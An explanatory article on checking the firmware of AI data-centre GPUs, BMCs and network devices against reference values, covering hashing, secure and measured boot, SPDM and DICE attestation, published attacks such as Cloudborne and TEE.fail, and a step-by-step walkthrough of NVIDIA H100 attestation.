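# Checking the firmware of AI data-centre hardware against databases of known-good images

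## What does it mean to check firmware against known-good images?

Firmware is software, stored on a device, that starts the device and controls its hardware. In an AI data centre, it runs on the graphics processors (GPUs) that train and run models, the network equipment that connects them, and the small controllers that operators use to manage the servers. Because firmware runs before and beneath the operating system, malicious firmware can survive a reboot, a wiped disk or a reinstalled operating system, and security software may never detect it.

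One defence is to compare the installed firmware with a copy that someone already trusts. MITRE D3FEND's *System Firmware Verification*, an entry in a public catalogue of defensive techniques, describes computing a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint) of the firmware on the system and comparing it with a hash computed in advance. If the hashes match, the firmware is identical to the trusted release. If they differ, a predefined response typically follows, such as disabling some devices or operations. The comparison is easy, but it is hard to get an accurate hash from the device and a trustworthy hash to compare it with.

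### The firmware in one AI server

A server built for AI is really a collection of computers in one case, and most of them run firmware of their own.

| Firmware | What it controls |
|---|---|
| VBIOS, the image stored on the GPU board | The start of the GPU, including the set-up of its memory and clocks |
| Microcode for the small processors inside the GPU | Scheduling of work, allocation of the GPU's resources, some security functions |
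| Network card, or data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processors and operating system | Traffic entering and leaving the server |
| Switch | The path that data takes between GPUs or between servers |
| Baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer for remote management | Power, remote console, boot settings, firmware updates |
| Host boot firmware, usually of the type called UEFI | The start of the main processor and the hand-over to the operating system |

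NVIDIA's GPUs contain a processor that schedules work and manages resources, and a separate secure processor for confidential computing and firmware verification, according to *MOLE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a conference presentation of an attack on GPU firmware. NVIDIA has released few details of either processor. AMD's GPUs have a comparable scheduler, which AMD documents publicly.

The BMC is the most powerful of these components. It works even when the server is off, and an administrator can use it to change boot settings or reinstall the operating system remotely. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* lists the DGX H100, NVIDIA's eight-GPU AI server, among the systems that rely on one. NVIDIA's security researchers analysed a widely used BMC firmware package from American Megatrends, found 18 vulnerabilities and wrote nine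 working exploits for them. From the BMC, they could write directly to the flash chip that holds the host's boot settings, and they used this to switch off Secure Boot, which protects the host against unauthorised boot code. Operators who check only the GPUs and the host therefore leave unchecked a component that can disable the host's defences.

### Two attacks

In February 2019 Eclypsium, a company that sells firmware security products, published a finding it named Cloudborne. Its researchers had rented a bare-metal server (a whole physical machine rather than a share of one) from IBM's SoftLayer cloud. They noted the serial numbers and confirmed that the BMC ran the latest firmware from the server's maker, Supermicro. Then they copied the BMC image, flipped one bit in a comment in one of its text files, and installed the altered image with an ordinary update tool. They also gave the BMC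 an extra administrator account. After returning the server to IBM, they kept requesting machines until they got the same one back, which was easier because they had picked a data centre with a small stock of that model.

IBM's clean-up between customers had removed the extra account, but the flipped bit and the BMC's logs from the earlier rental were still there. The BMC's root password had not changed.

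A flipped bit in a comment does nothing, so the experiment demonstrated persistence but not theft. The change survived because IBM had not reinstalled the BMC firmware, not because it was harmless. A harmful image would not necessarily have been blocked either. The host can send commands to the BMC without a password, so the only barrier is a signature check on the new image. Eclypsium notes that some BMCs lack that check and that flaws in others let malware bypass it. IBM rated the problem as low in severity, while Eclypsium scored it 9.3 out of 10, arguing that a BMC can reach the host's files, memory and network connection. Eclypsium has a commercial interest in a high score, but its description of what a BMC can reach agrees with NVIDIA's later results.

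The practice that made Cloudborne possible is common in AI computing. According to Eclypsium's *GPUHammer Vulnerability*, specialised AI clouds typically give each customer dedicated GPU servers, then reclaim them for the next customer.

MOLE, an attack that Lu and colleagues presented in October 2025, targets the firmware of Arm's Mali GPUs, which manufacturers build into phones, tablets and embedded boards. A Mali GPU contains a microcontroller that schedules its tasks, and the host's driver loads the microcontroller's firmware from a file each time the GPU starts. The researchers altered that firmware so that it wrote a marker value into ordinary memory at reset. The value appeared, which showed that nothing had verified the image. They were then able to make the same write to memory belonging to a trusted execution environment (TEE), which even the operating system is not supposed to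 access.

Data for a protected task passes through the untrusted driver in encrypted form, and the TEE decrypts it inside protected memory so that the GPU can compute on it. Once the data is decrypted, the malicious firmware reads it. *FAARM* (Hasan, 2025), which proposes a defence against MOLE, reports that the attacker can extract over 40 megabytes per second and can also tamper with an AI model's output while everything appears normal. The attacker must already control the operating system's kernel, which is difficult to achieve, but TEEs are designed to protect data even when that happens.

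Lu and colleagues demonstrated the MOLE attack only on Mali, an embedded GPU, so their demonstration does not support Hasan's claim that the same weakness affects cloud accelerators. They note that NVIDIA has a processor for verifying firmware and that AMD does not allow modified firmware. The attack's lesson about privilege still applies to data centres, because a GPU's scheduler can read whatever the GPU computes on, and so can anyone who replaces its firmware.

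### What a hash is

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a value of fixed length. SHA-256, one of the most widely used, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits, whether the input is a sentence or a firmware image of many megabytes. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) standard that defines SHA-256, any change to the input will, "with a very high probability", change the output.

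GIGAcalculator's *SHA-256 Generator*, an online tool, gives a convenient example with two sentences that differ in one letter:

```
The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog
d7a8fbb307d78094 ... 37c9e592

The quick brown fox jumps over tha lazy dog
77125ec2f977a62a ... 855d15f4
```

In the usual encoding, the one-byte codes for "e" and "a" differ by a single bit. Yet the two full hashes agree in only 6 of their 64 digits, and about 4 would match by chance. The bit that Eclypsium flipped in a comment would have changed the hash of the BMC image just as thoroughly, and anyone comparing a true hash of that image with Supermicro's release would have caught the change. But a hash doesn't show how large or dangerous a change is, because an edited comment and a working implant both produce a completely different number.

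The comparison is safe only if an attacker cannot build a malicious image with the same hash as a good one. NIST's *Hash Functions* distinguishes two kinds of resistance to such attacks. Second-preimage resistance means that nobody, given one input, can feasibly find another with the same hash. Collision resistance means that nobody can feasibly find any two different inputs that share a hash. A collision is easier to find than a second preimage because the attacker can choose both inputs.

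An outsider who wants to pass off a different image as a maker's published release must find one that matches the release's published hash. The check therefore relies on the hash function's second-preimage resistance. For SHA-256, NIST puts this strength at 256 − L bits, where L is the base-2 logarithm of the number of 512-bit blocks in the message. A 32-megabyte image is 2²⁸ bits long, so L is 19 and the strength is 237 bits. An attacker would need roughly 2²³⁷ attempts, far more than any conceivable computer could make.

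An attacker who works for the maker or a supplier may be able to influence the image before anyone records its hash. This attacker can prepare a harmless image and a malicious one with the same hash, submit the harmless one for approval, and install the other later. Preventing this requires collision resistance, which for SHA-256 is 128 bits and still ample. The older SHA-1 function is too weak. NIST lists its collision resistance at below 80 bits, and in 2017 researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. A database of SHA-1 hashes would therefore offer little protection against the insider, although it would still stop the outsider.

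### Signatures, secure boot, measured boot and reference values

People often call firmware "verified" without saying which of several checks they mean. These checks use similar cryptography but happen at different times and catch different problems.

The most common check verifies a signature before installation. The maker hashes the new image and uses a private key to compute a signature over the hash. The device holds the matching public key and installs the image only if the signature is valid. A valid signature shows that the image came from the holder of the private key and that nobody has altered it since. The same public key can verify every release the maker has signed, so no list of hashes is necessary. But the check runs only during updates, so an attacker who can write directly to the flash chip, as NVIDIA's researchers did from the BMC, bypasses it. An old release with known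 flaws also keeps its valid signature, so blocking a rollback to it takes a separate rule about versions. Hasan's proposed defence for Mali GPUs is a fuller check. It verifies the signature, accepts only a version newer than the last accepted one, then locks the memory so that nobody can swap the image between the check and its use. Hasan tested the design in a software emulation and not on a real GPU.

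Secure boot repeats the signature check every time the device starts. Code that the manufacturer has fixed in the hardware verifies the first piece of firmware, which verifies the next, and so on. If a signature fails, the device does not run that code. This catches an image that was written to the flash chip outside the normal update process. Hasan observes that main processors commonly have such a chain, whereas the microcontrollers inside GPUs often depend on the host to load their firmware unchecked. That generalisation fits Mali GPUs better than NVIDIA's. Secure boot does not report its result outside the machine, so a customer renting the server cannot see whether it was on, or which of the maker's many signed releases it allowed to run.

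Measured boot records the code that runs during start-up but does not block any of it. Each stage hashes the next stage before running it and stores the result, called a measurement, where the next stage cannot alter it. In the standard example, permanent code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, which then measures the operating system's kernel. This order is useful because the hash of any malicious code is recorded before that code starts running. No earlier stage measures the permanent code, so all the other measurements depend on it, and engineers call it the root of trust.

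A record of this kind is a list of long numbers that mean little until somebody compares them with reference values, the measurements that trusted releases are expected to produce. A reference database stores these values. An operator can use the comparison to identify exactly which release a device is running, which a valid signature alone does not show. The comparison can also expose images that pass every signature check, such as an old release with a known vulnerability, a release that the maker has withdrawn, or malware signed with a stolen key. An operator can also be stricter than the maker by approving only one of the dozens of releases the maker has signed. The database takes work to maintain because someone must collect a value for every release of every component, and the commercial databases that attempt this are correspondingly large.

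None of these checks makes the others redundant. Secure boot can stop bad code before it does any harm. A later comparison can't, but it can let someone outside the machine detect that secure boot was off or allowed the wrong release to run.

### Who does what

Checking a machine's firmware remotely involves several parties. The usual names for them come from Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, published as RFC 9334 in January 2023. It provides a vocabulary and a model for attestation, the procedure in which a device supplies evidence of its state and another party judges that evidence. Other documents specify the data formats and protocols.

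The device, called the attester, produces evidence, which is a set of measurements that it usually signs. The verifier, a program or service, compares the evidence with reference values under a policy that its owner has set, and issues a verdict. A reference value provider, typically the manufacturer, supplies the reference values. The relying party acts on the verdict. In one of the architecture's use cases, a company wants to run its machine-learning model on hardware it does not control. The company's server is the relying party, and it releases the model, or the key to decrypt it, only after the device has passed.

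One more role, the endorser, is easy to confuse with the reference value provider because the manufacturer usually fills both. The reference value provider supplies the values that a good measurement should match. The endorser vouches that the device can take measurements and sign them properly, for instance by issuing a certificate for a key that exists only inside the chip. The check needs both because reference values are often public, and without an endorsement any program could send the verifier the right numbers.

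Birkholz and colleagues note that other documents call reference values "known-good values" or "golden measurements". Their architecture permits comparisons other than the test for equality that those terms suggest, such as a rule that a version number be at least 5. It also permits one organisation to hold several roles. A GPU maker might endorse the device, supply the reference values and run the verifier, in which case the relying party is trusting one company for all three.

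The verdict can reach a relying party in two ways. In what the architecture calls the passport model, the device sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a verdict, and presents it to any relying party that asks. In the background-check model, the device sends its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to a verifier and waits for the verdict.

An AI server complicates this a little because it contains many devices. Birkholz and colleagues call such a machine a composite device, and give the example of a large router in which each slot produces its own evidence and a main slot collects it all and passes it to the verifier. A server with eight GPUs, several network cards and a BMC is also a composite device. The relying party can trust the whole server only after the verifier has checked every component, because good results for all eight GPUs would not cover the BMC.

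## How does the checker learn what a device is running, and can the device lie?

Every firmware check needs some component to supply a version number, a copy of the image or a hash to compare with the reference database. An attacker who controls that component can make it supply the value for a known-good image, and the device will then pass the check even if the database is perfect. Operators have four main ways to get the value. They differ in which component must be uncompromised for the value to be accurate, and in whether the value describes the code stored on the device or the code it is running.

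| How the checker gets the value | What must be uncompromised | What the value describes |
|---|---|---|
| Version string from the device | The firmware under suspicion | A label, which need not match the code |
| Image read through the host or BMC | The software that carries out the read, and often the device's own firmware | Stored code |
| Image read directly from the flash chip | The chip and the reading equipment | Stored code |
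| Measurements signed by a root of trust | The measuring code and the signing key | Code loaded at the last start |

### Version strings

The easiest method is to read the version number that the device reports through its driver or the BMC. Almost every device reports one, and operators can use it to find machines that missed an update. It is no use against an attacker, because the firmware under suspicion supplies the number. An attacker may not even need to fake it. The BMC image that Eclypsium altered in the Cloudborne experiment differed from Supermicro's release by one bit in a comment, so its version number stayed the same.

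Malware has faked this answer. In December 2021 the Iranian security company Amnpardaz described iLOBleed, an implant it had found in iLO, the BMC in Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) servers. The implant blocked firmware updates, simulated their installation and displayed the new version number. HPE had fixed a critical flaw in that generation of iLO in 2017, but if an administrator had tried to update an infected server, they would have seen a success message and the malware would have remained.

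### Images read through the host or the BMC

A checker can instead copy the whole image and compute the hash itself. A tool on the host requests the flash chip's contents through the chipset or the device's driver, or management software requests them through the BMC. Any altered byte in the copy changes the hash, even if the version number is the same.

The copy still passes through software that an attacker may control. Malicious boot firmware can leave code running at a privilege level the operating system cannot inspect, and that code can intercept the request for a copy and return a clean image. With a GPU or a network card, the device's own firmware often handles the request, so the checker is again relying on the firmware it is meant to check.

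The checker can also read the host's boot firmware through the BMC, which works even if the host's operating system is compromised. But the BMC can be compromised too, and NVIDIA's researchers used that same route to change the host's boot settings. Reading the image through both the BMC and the host's operating system is still worthwhile, because the two copies will differ if someone has altered the image and controls only one of the routes.

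Even an accurate copy shows only the stored code. A device loads its firmware into memory when it starts, and the running code can differ from the stored image if someone has replaced the image since then. Some firmware is not stored on the device at all. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) traces how NVIDIA's H100 GPU gets the firmware for its scheduling processor. NVIDIA ships this firmware with its driver. At start-up the driver places it in system memory, another processor on the GPU checks NVIDIA's signature on the first part, and the first part then checks the rest. A copy of the GPU's flash chip would miss this firmware. The operator can hash the file on the host's disk, but that doesn't prove that the GPU loaded that file.

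### Images read from the flash chip

An engineer can connect a reader to the flash chip's pins, usually with the machine switched off, and copy the image while none of the machine's software is running. The copy depends only on the chip and the reader, so it is the best evidence of what a device has stored. The engineer must then separate code from data, because settings, logs and serial numbers are often stored on the same chip and differ between healthy machines.

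The method is too slow for routine use in a data centre with tens of thousands of GPUs. Some boards get part of the benefit from a separate security chip. Gu and colleagues describe one used in some NVIDIA products, Microchip's CEC1736. It authenticates the firmware of the GPU's first security processor, and that processor's permanent boot code authenticates the same firmware again. Both check a signature, but neither gives the operator a copy of the firmware to hash.

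A checker can match firmware to a known-good image even when both are encrypted. Buhren and Krachenfels (2021) found in *One Glitch to Rule Them All* that AMD encrypts parts of the secure processor's firmware on its Zen 3 server processors. A checker can hash the encrypted bytes and compare them with a release that AMD distributes in the same encrypted form, but it can't examine what the code does.

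### Measurements signed by a root of trust

Measured boot is meant to provide evidence of which code a server started, without anyone opening it, but a valid signature does not guarantee that a measurement is true. In *BIOS Chronomancy* (2013), Butterworth, Kallenberg, Kovah and Herzog studied a Dell laptop with a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that stores and signs measurements. The code that took the first measurement was in the same rewritable flash chip as the rest of the boot firmware. The researchers replaced it with code that sent the TPM the hash of the original firmware. The TPM worked correctly, so a verifier would have received a valid signature on a false measurement.

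Signed measurements can therefore be trusted only if the code that takes the first measurement cannot be changed and the firmware being measured cannot use the signing key to sign a false report.

#### The SPDM exchange

The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) is a standard way for a component to deliver such evidence. The DMTF, an industry standards body, publishes it. The checker is the requester and the device is the responder. Alves, Albertini and Simplicio (2023), in *Benchmarking the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) for component authentication*, set out the messages of version 1.1, which run in this order:

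1. The two sides agree on a protocol version, on the optional features they both support, and on the cryptographic algorithms they will use.
2. The requester asks for hashes of the device's certificates. If it does not already hold those certificates, it fetches them and checks that they lead back to a maker it trusts. Certificates are public, so an impostor could have copied them.
3. The requester sends a challenge containing a nonce, a fresh random number. The device signs a reply that covers the nonce, which proves that something with access to the private key is answering now.
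4. The requester asks for the measurements, again with a nonce. The device returns them with a signature, and the requester compares them with reference values.
5. If the two sides want to encrypt their later traffic, they agree on a session key.

The standard requires only the three pairs of messages in step 1. Another 14 pairs are optional, and a device may return its measurements unsigned. A buyer who reads that a network card "supports SPDM" should therefore ask whether it returns signed measurements, and of which firmware.

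Where the requester runs also matters. *A UEFI System with SPDM to Protect Against Unauthorized Device Connections* (2026) puts it in the host's boot firmware, which can then check devices before the operating system starts. But malicious boot firmware can approve any device. A remote verifier avoids this problem by choosing the nonce and checking the signature itself, so the host only carries messages. *EnclaveX* (2026) explains that NVIDIA's GPUs support this by including the verifier's nonce in their report and signing all of it.

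Gu and colleagues describe a further precaution. On the H100, the verifier gets part of the certificate chain from NVIDIA's driver, including the root certificate on which all the others depend. A compromised driver could supply a chain that ends in an attacker's own root, so the verifier discards the driver's root certificate and uses its own copy.

#### What SPDM costs

Alves and colleagues timed the exchange on a simple emulated random number generator with five measurements. The requester took 7.9 milliseconds to fetch and verify the measurements when it requested all five at once, and 9.0 milliseconds when it requested them one by one. The slowest steps were fetching and checking the certificates (17.4 milliseconds) and agreeing on a session key (13.5 milliseconds). The whole start-up exchange took roughly 50 milliseconds.

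The researchers also built a virtual hard disk with SPDM. Average boot time for a small Linux system was 66 milliseconds longer with SPDM, rising from 3.48 to 3.55 seconds. This difference is weak evidence by itself, because they collected only 15 boot times and the standard deviation was about a second, but it is consistent with the total time of the messages, which they timed separately.

The emulator ran on a fast desktop processor, and a real device that signs with a small microcontroller will probably be slower. Even if each check took ten times as long, a server could check 20 components one after another in about ten seconds. Large servers often take minutes to start, so the delay is not a good reason to skip the check. A firmware check does not require encrypting all later traffic, which cut the virtual disk's read speed from 2.0 gigabytes per second to 28 megabytes per second in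 one benchmark.

### Keys that change with the firmware

If malicious firmware could use the key that signed for the good firmware, it could sign the good firmware's hash. One defence is to make the key depend on the firmware. The Trusted Computing Group, another industry standards body, has standardised a scheme of this kind called DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine). Its central calculation is:

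```
s = KDF(U, H(F))
```

U is a secret value unique to the chip, F is the first piece of replaceable firmware, H is a hash function, and KDF is a one-way function that turns its inputs into key material. At each start, permanent code reads U, hashes F and computes s. Before F runs, the permanent code blocks all access to U until the next reset. The device generates a signing key pair from s.

If an attacker replaces F with a malicious version, F′, then H(F′) differs from H(F), so the permanent code computes a different secret and the device gets a different key pair. The malicious firmware cannot compute the old key because that requires U, which is no longer accessible. It can sign any message, but only with a key that the verifier does not associate with the good release.

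Ordinary firmware updates also change the key. The device then needs a certificate for its new key, and the verifier needs a measurement to identify which firmware the key belongs to.

Gu and colleagues found a version of this scheme in the H100. NVIDIA burns a unique Device Identity Key into each GPU during manufacture. At start-up, the GPU combines a secret stored in its fuses with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key, the Attestation Key, and signs a certificate for it with the Device Identity Key. The Attestation Key then signs the GPU's report of its measurements. Some details are uncertain because NVIDIA has not published the firmware that does this. Gu and colleagues worked from patents, talks and intercepted messages, and these sources conflict on which of the GPU's internal processors handles attestation.

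AMD ties the signing key to the firmware more loosely in SEV-SNP, the technology in its server processors that protects virtual machines from the host. The processor derives the key from fused secrets and the security version numbers of its firmware, as Buhren and Krachenfels worked out by reverse engineering. After an update, customers can insist on a key for a recent version, so a key stolen from an older version is no longer useful. But two images with the same version numbers produce the same key, so the key does not identify an exact image.

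### Stolen keys and borrowed evidence

All of this depends on the fused secret staying secret and the permanent code behaving as designed. Buhren and Krachenfels broke both conditions on AMD's processors. They used fault injection, disturbing a chip's electrical supply so that it makes a mistake. This made the permanent boot code accept a public key they had chosen, which let them load firmware that AMD had not signed. The equipment cost about $40, and the attack worked on all three generations of AMD server processor that then supported the technology.

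They then extracted the processors' signing keys. An attacker with these keys can forge attestation reports and deceive the owner of a virtual machine on another host, without physical access to that host. The researchers also extracted the secret values behind the versioned keys, which let them compute a valid key for any combination of firmware versions. A machine with old or malicious firmware could therefore present evidence that it was fully up to date, and changing the version number would not shut the attacker out. AMD acknowledged the findings but gave no official statement about the attack.

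#### TEE.fail

In October 2025, *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, described an attack that recovers signing keys by monitoring a server's memory. The researchers placed a device costing under $1,000 between the processor and its memory. Intel and AMD encrypt the memory of confidential virtual machines, which even the host's administrator is not supposed to be able to read. But the encryption is deterministic, so identical data written to the same place always looks the same when encrypted. From these repetitions, the researchers recovered the key used to authenticate an Intel processor's attestation reports, on a fully updated machine with Intel's highest trust status. They could then use the key to sign a report about software that the machine was not running.

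The researchers' attack also undermined GPU attestation, although they did not extract a key from any GPU. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode requires a GPU to work with a confidential virtual machine on the main processor. In *C8s* (2026), a design for running protected workloads across many servers, the main processor is the trust anchor for both. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes one way to link them, in which software places the GPU's signed report inside the processor's report so that the processor's signature covers both. Anyone with a stolen processor key can produce that signature for a report containing any GPU's report.

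Chuang and colleagues presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. The attestation checks passed while they ran AI workloads with no protection. The measurements could have matched every reference value, even though they described a GPU in the other computer.

A nonce stops an attacker from reusing an old report, but it does not prevent this kind of relay, because the attacker can forward a new nonce to a genuine GPU and pass back the answer. The decentralised system also accepts later requests from a virtual machine only if they come from its original internet address. This makes it harder to move a captured exchange to another site, but it would not expose a machine that stays at its registered address and gets its GPU evidence from elsewhere.

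#### The makers' replies

Intel repeated in its announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) that it considers such physical attacks out of scope. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations for the same reason. Intel also told the researchers that no microcode update could change the memory encryption on existing processors, so these machines will stay vulnerable. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside research.

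The risk of someone fitting a device to the memory depends on who is checking whom. A company that checks servers in its own locked building has guards and cameras to help prevent this. A customer who rents a server from a company it does not trust lacks that protection, because that company owns the building. Intel sensibly advises those who rely on attestation to understand how well the platform is physically protected, but a distant customer will find this hard to do.

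Relays are easier to catch if the verifier knows which device should answer. Every H100 has its own identity certificate, so an operator who records the certificates at delivery can reject a valid report from a GPU not on the list. *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Boyens, Brown and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates a general version of this practice with several computer makers. The maker stores in each device a verifiable record that ties the device's components to its identity, and the customer checks the record on delivery and periodically afterwards.

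Cloud customers rarely have such a list. Chuang and colleagues report that some services now check that a processor is in a known cloud facility, or accept only named processors in places known to be secure. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) proposes to recognise an individual GPU by small differences in its memory timing, and to tie that identity to a network location. The method needs no key from the maker, but it does not measure the GPU's firmware.

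### Timing instead of keys

Older devices often have no root of trust that can sign anything, so researchers have tried to check them by timing their responses. The verifier sends a random challenge, and the device computes a checksum over its own code that depends on the challenge. An attacker who has altered the code can still produce the right checksum by keeping a clean copy and redirecting reads to it, but the redirection takes extra instructions. If the original checksum program is as fast as the hardware allows, those instructions make the response late.

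*VIPER* (2011), by Li, McCune and Perrig, applied this to peripherals, with the host's processor as the verifier and a Netgear network card as the device. Malicious firmware on a network card can send the challenge to a faster computer and return that computer's answer, so VIPER's protocol also relies on the delay that forwarding adds. In tests, it detected the software attacks on peripheral firmware known at the time. The verifier had to trust the host's processor and know the card's hardware exactly. *BIOS Chronomancy*, by Butterworth and colleagues, proposed timing as the remedy for the false measurements, because code that forged the boot firmware's hash would take measurably longer to run.

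#### SAGE on a data-centre GPU

*SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) implements a timing check for NVIDIA's A100, the generation before the H100. The verifier runs on the host's processor in an Intel SGX enclave, a type of trusted execution environment. It loads a checksum program onto the GPU, sends it challenges and times the replies. The program uses all of the GPU's main processing units and as many registers as possible, to leave an attacker no idle capacity. It reads its own code in an unpredictable order, so an attacker must intercept every read.

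The GPU executes the main loop 100,000 times in each run, so even a tiny addition to it adds up. An untampered run took 0.4941 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0009. The researchers set the limit at 0.4964 seconds, which they expected an untampered GPU to exceed about once in 200 runs. When they added a single instruction that does nothing, the average rose to 0.4977 seconds, and the fastest run took 0.4966 seconds, just over the limit.

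That result comes from a version of the program without one of its main defences. In the full design, the program rewrites some of its own instructions as it runs, to stop an attacker from running altered code while computing the checksum over a clean copy. On the A100 this delayed the fetching of instructions and cut the program to 75 per cent of the GPU's peak performance, so an attacker could use the spare capacity to hide extra work. The researchers restored full performance by adding an inner loop, but the verifier took between 8 and 39 minutes, depending on the machine, to compute the same checksum on an ordinary processor, which they judged impractical. SAGE therefore showed that the timing can be precise enough, but did not demonstrate a complete and practical version for the A100.

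Its assumptions are also demanding. The verifier must know the GPU's exact model, memory layout and clock speed, and must trust NVIDIA's driver. The attacker must not have a faster GPU available to help. Ivanov and colleagues argue that a shorter challenge would expose a remote helper, because the network delay would exceed the margin for error. In the half-second test that margin was about 2.3 milliseconds, which is longer than a typical round trip inside a data centre, so a helper in the same building could have gone unnoticed. The design also assumes that SGX is secure, but TEE.fail extracted SGX attestation keys from newer Intel processors.

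SAGE establishes that a chosen program runs unaltered on the GPU's computing cores. It does not hash the VBIOS or the scheduler's firmware, so it produces no hash to look up in a reference database. VIPER is closer to a firmware check, but its evidence comes from an old, simple network card. A modern DPU with its own operating system would be much harder to time.

### If the signature scheme weakens

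A signed measurement relies on a hash function to identify the firmware and a signature scheme to show which device reported it. The two can fail separately because SPDM treats them as separate choices. For example, the test device that Alves and colleagues built hashed its measurements with SHA-384 and signed them with an elliptic-curve scheme. If signatures became forgeable, an attacker could install any image, copy the published hash of a good release and forge the device's signature over it, even if the hash stayed sound and nobody could build a malicious image with the same hash as a good one. Deriving the signing key from the firmware would not prevent this if the weakness let an attacker calculate a private key from the public key in its certificate.

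If the signature scheme were broken, an image read directly from the flash chip would still be useful, because the read does not depend on a signature. The operator would also need reference hashes from a source that did not depend on the broken scheme, such as a list saved before the weakness appeared. These slow comparisons would matter more than before, because update checks and secure boot also verify signatures and could begin to accept forged firmware.

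In February 2025 Google found that AMD's signature check for microcode, the low-level code that controls how a processor carries out instructions, relied on an insecure hash. According to a timeline by the security blog Unmitigated Risk, malicious microcode could therefore load even on machines using SEV-SNP. Makers sign an image's hash, so a broken hash function defeats both the signature check and the database lookup.

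Makers can update a device to replace a weak signature scheme only if the code and keys that use it can be changed. A root of trust is deliberately permanent, so if its read-only code can verify only one kind of signature, or its fused identity key works with only one, the device depends on that scheme until the operator replaces the hardware.

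## How is a single GPU checked, step by step?

NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell data-centre GPUs sign measurements of the firmware they have loaded, and NVIDIA publishes the reference values. A customer can therefore check one of these GPUs without opening the server or obtaining a copy of the firmware.

Suppose a company rents a confidential virtual machine with an H100, a Hopper GPU, attached. The company does not trust the owner of the host, and it wants to know what the GPU is running before sending a model there. The verifier is a program inside the virtual machine that reaches the GPU through NVIDIA's driver. The steps for a Blackwell GPU are the same.

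### The GPU's certificates

The verifier first generates a nonce of 32 bytes, which the GPU will have to include in its signed report.

The verifier then checks that the GPU is genuine NVIDIA hardware. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) describes a chain of five certificates. The GPU supplies two of them: the Attestation Certificate, which contains the public key for checking the report, and the Device Identity Certificate, which is unique to that GPU. The driver supplies the Provisioner, Model and Root certificates, which link the GPU to NVIDIA. The verifier replaces the driver's root certificate with its own copy, then checks the signatures along the chain.

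A certificate's signature remains valid even if NVIDIA has revoked the certificate, for instance because a key leaked. The verifier therefore queries NVIDIA's revocation service about each certificate, using the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). The service returns "good", "revoked" or "unknown". According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, a reference to the fields in the final result, the verifier also checks that the response is validly signed and contains the nonce sent in the request. Without that nonce, the host, which carries the network traffic, could replay a response from before the revocation.

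Another test compares the firmware identifier in the attestation key's certificate with the one in the report, and the check fails if they differ.

### The signed report

The verifier now sends its nonce to the GPU and asks for the report, which is an SPDM measurements message. Gu and colleagues found that it holds 64 records, each with a hash and two fields for its format and size. A separate block identifies the driver and VBIOS versions. The GPU signs the report with its attestation key.

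The verifier checks the signature and the nonce. It also compares the two versions in the report with those the driver returns when queried directly. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*, in the edition for its Python tools, lists a mismatch as a reason for failure.

The verifier now has good evidence that a genuine GPU has just produced these 64 values. It still needs to find out which values a trusted release would produce.

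### From a version number to a manifest

NVIDIA publishes a signed file called a reference integrity manifest (RIM) for each VBIOS release, listing that release's reference values. It also publishes one for each driver release, because the driver brings further firmware with it. NVIDIA generates these files when it builds the releases. If a GPU had 20 VBIOS releases and 30 driver releases, keeping the manifests separate would mean making 50 of them instead of one for each of the 600 combinations.

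The verifier uses the versions in the report to work out which files to request. NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* gives these two identifiers:

```
NV_GPU_DRIVER_GH100_535.104.05
NV_GPU_VBIOS_1010_0200_882_96005E0001
```

In the driver's identifier, GH100 is the chip inside the H100, and 535.104.05 is the driver version. The VBIOS identifier ends with a version that NVIDIA's tools would normally display as 96.00.5E.00.01. The three numbers before it appear to identify the variant of the board and chip, since different boards need different VBIOS images.

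The verifier requests both files from NVIDIA's RIM service, an online store of manifests. If the service has no file for a version, the check cannot succeed, even if the firmware is genuine. NVIDIA supports the procedure only for particular combinations of GPU, VBIOS and driver, which it lists in its *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*.

Outsiders can see which releases the store covers. A wiki page from an IETF working group shows that in April 2025 anyone could list the identifier of every manifest in the service without an account. NVIDIA later announced that it would require an access key from 15 August 2025. It may not enforce this strictly, because Intel (2026) warns that NVIDIA's remote verification service may slow or interrupt requests without a key, which implies that some still succeed.

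For Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, each manifest is an XML file that gives the product and version, followed by a list of measurements. Each entry has an index, a flag showing whether it is active, the number of alternative values it allows, and the values themselves, which are SHA-384 hashes.

The verifier checks each manifest before using it. It confirms that the manifest has the right structure, that its certificates lead to a root certificate the verifier already holds, that NVIDIA has not revoked those certificates, and that the signature on the file is valid. It also confirms that the manifest's version matches the one the GPU reported, which catches a genuine manifest for the wrong release.

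### The comparison

Let D be the set of indexes that the driver manifest marks as active, and V the set that the VBIOS manifest marks as active. For each of these indexes i, let m_i be the measurement the GPU reported and R_i the set of values that the manifest allows. The GPU passes the comparison if:

```
m_i ∈ R_i   for every i in D ∪ V
```

The check fails if both manifests have an active entry at the same index, because the verifier would then have two sets of allowed values for one measurement.

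Here are three invented records, with the hashes shortened:

| Index i | Manifest | Allowed values R_i | Reported value m_i | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | VBIOS | 7c1e… | 7c1e… | Match |
| 11 | Driver | a90b… or 35fd… | 35fd… | Match |
| 12 | Driver | e2d4… | 08b7… | No match |

This GPU fails because of the value at index 12. The rule has no threshold or score, so one mismatch fails the GPU even if the other 63 values match. The rule tests whether each value belongs to a set because a single release can have more than one acceptable value for the same measurement, as at index 11. The GPU needs to match only one of them.

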